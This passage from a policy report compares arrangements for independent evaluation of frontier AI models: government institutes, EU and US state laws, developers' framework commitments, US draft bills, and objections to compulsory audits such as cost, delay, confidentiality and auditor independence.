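Government institutes don't need a developer's money, and a law can give them access. The American centre has so far relied on voluntary agreements. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill from June 2026, would have given it a legal basis and $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. *Frontier AI Auditing* puts the British institute's annual funding at £66 million.

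Governments can also have conflicts of interest. In May, the White House was considering forming a group of officials and industry executives to work out how the government could examine new models before release. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objected that a review the companies helped to design would not be independent, and that a review without consequences would not be meaningful oversight. Establishing the centre in law would make it harder to abolish, but officials could still order it to withhold its findings unless the law required publication.

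*Frontier AI Auditing* prefers private auditors under public rules, partly because governments struggle to hire enough experts and partly to avoid giving one institution too much power over AI. The arrangements differ as follows:

| | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who sees the results | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Unsettled, but the paper warns against letting companies choose freely | Unsettled, but not the company from level 3 upwards | The board, executives and sometimes regulators see the full report | The company or auditor, in summary or with redactions |
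| Forum proposal | Not specified | Companies, governments and donors | The public | The evaluator, on release day |
| Government institutes | The government | Taxpayers | The government, and usually the developer | The government, or the developer in its system card |

### What the law required in December 2026

A law can require a developer to disclose its own results or to give outside testers access to its models. Disclosure gives the public more information, but that information still comes from the developer, and only outside testing produces a new measurement.

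| Rule | Duty to disclose the developer's own work | Duty to admit outside testers |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes, to the EU's AI Office | Yes, if the developer can find qualified ones |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, to the public | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | No |

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. They can show compliance by signing a voluntary code of practice, which requires them to give the AI Office a safety framework describing how they manage severe risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that the code also requires independent outside evaluations, including after release, unless signatories cannot find qualified assessors. Because so few evaluators are available, that exception could let signatories skip many of these evaluations. As of January 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

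California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The law may also discourage ambitious promises, since a company that skips outside testing risks a fine only if it had promised to do it.

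### What developers promise

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI rated the frameworks of twelve developers in December 2025. One of their 65 criteria was whether outsiders would repeat the company's capability evaluations or run them in its place. Anthropic scored 50%, OpenAI and Amazon 25%, and Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI 10%. The other five scored zero. Even the highest-scoring companies kept the decision about whether to involve outsiders. All twelve scored zero on a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

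A company can commit to an external audit without committing to have any tests repeated. G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for involving external auditors because it commits to a yearly audit, but it scored zero for repeated evaluations. Its auditors would check whether the company had followed its own framework, which they could do without running a model.

The ratings involve judgement, and they cover published promises rather than conduct. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, later agreed to admit embedded evaluators. Two of the raters, Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos, also co-authored *Frontier AI Auditing*, so the two works are not fully independent judgements of the value of outside checks.

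### The American proposals

The Great American AI Act draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that make the most powerful models to disclose, before releasing a model, which risks they had assessed and what they had found. They would also have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The auditors would have checked whether each company followed its own safety plan.

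The American evaluation centre would have certified the auditors. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the bill would also have brought the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. Unions, consumer advocates and a formal commission of House Democrats quickly rejected the draft.

Anthropic circulated its own bill in the autumn. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each developer and its models, and would have 72 hours to report any imminent risk of the kinds the bill lists. The bill would also override some state rules on outside evaluation. Anthropic was therefore helping to write the rules for its own evaluators, which is a reason to examine the details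 closely but doesn't make the reporting duty a bad idea.

By early December, three newer bills were before Congress, but none had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations and give the government power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive.

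A White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If the companies also choose and pay these auditors, as "hire" suggests, the arrangement will resemble the one that failed in Gujarat.

All these plans mainly address severe risks. They could give the public better evidence on whether a model can help with a cyberattack, for example, but they seem unlikely to produce outside checks on the coding and mathematics scores that companies advertise.

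### Objections to compulsory evaluation

Cost is a minor problem for the largest companies. A level 2 audit at $1 million would cost 0.2% of the June draft's annual revenue threshold. But *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that some start-ups might give up on a product if they had to pay for an audit, which is an argument for exempting smaller companies.

Time is a bigger constraint, because a level 2 audit takes months and a company may update its models in the meantime. The paper proposes examining slow-changing matters such as management once or twice a year, reviewing major releases as they happen, and monitoring the rest automatically. This would avoid most of the delay, but scores published on release day would get only a quick check.

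Auditors who work for several developers could leak secrets, even by accident. Companies negotiating a merger face the same problem and often let a separate team study confidential files in an isolated computing environment. AI developers could do the same, or show different auditors different parts of their work. But dividing the work may hide problems that are visible only when someone sees several parts together.

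*Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI. To keep auditors independent without shrinking this pool too much, the paper proposes barring lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but letting recent employees of AI companies do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction.

Financial independence rules from other industries don't fit a market this small. In accounting, regulators often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An AI auditor whose clients all paid the same fees would need at least seven to stay under 15%, and ten to stay within 10%. There are barely that many frontier developers, so every auditor would have to work for nearly all of them. The paper suggests that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors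 could take on other kinds of clients.

A licence could entrench evaluators that already have experience inside AI companies, which at present largely means METR. Legal risk could also favour established evaluators, since a small newcomer can't easily afford to fight a lawsuit from a developer that disputes its findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice.

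The forum proposal would allow a single evaluator or, preferably, specialists in subjects such as coding and biosecurity. Specialists would know their subjects better, but with only one per subject, the public would still have a single source on every question. If the law also fixed one standard method, a fault like the one in the ARC-AGI-3 harness might go unnoticed.

Compulsory evaluation would create steady demand, and new evaluators could use the income to train staff. Legislators could license several bodies, let them choose their own methods, and have a second body repeat a random part of each audit, much as the colleges did in Gujarat. If cost were proportional to the work, repeating a fifth of a $1 million audit would add about $200,000, plus the cost of the second body learning the company's systems.
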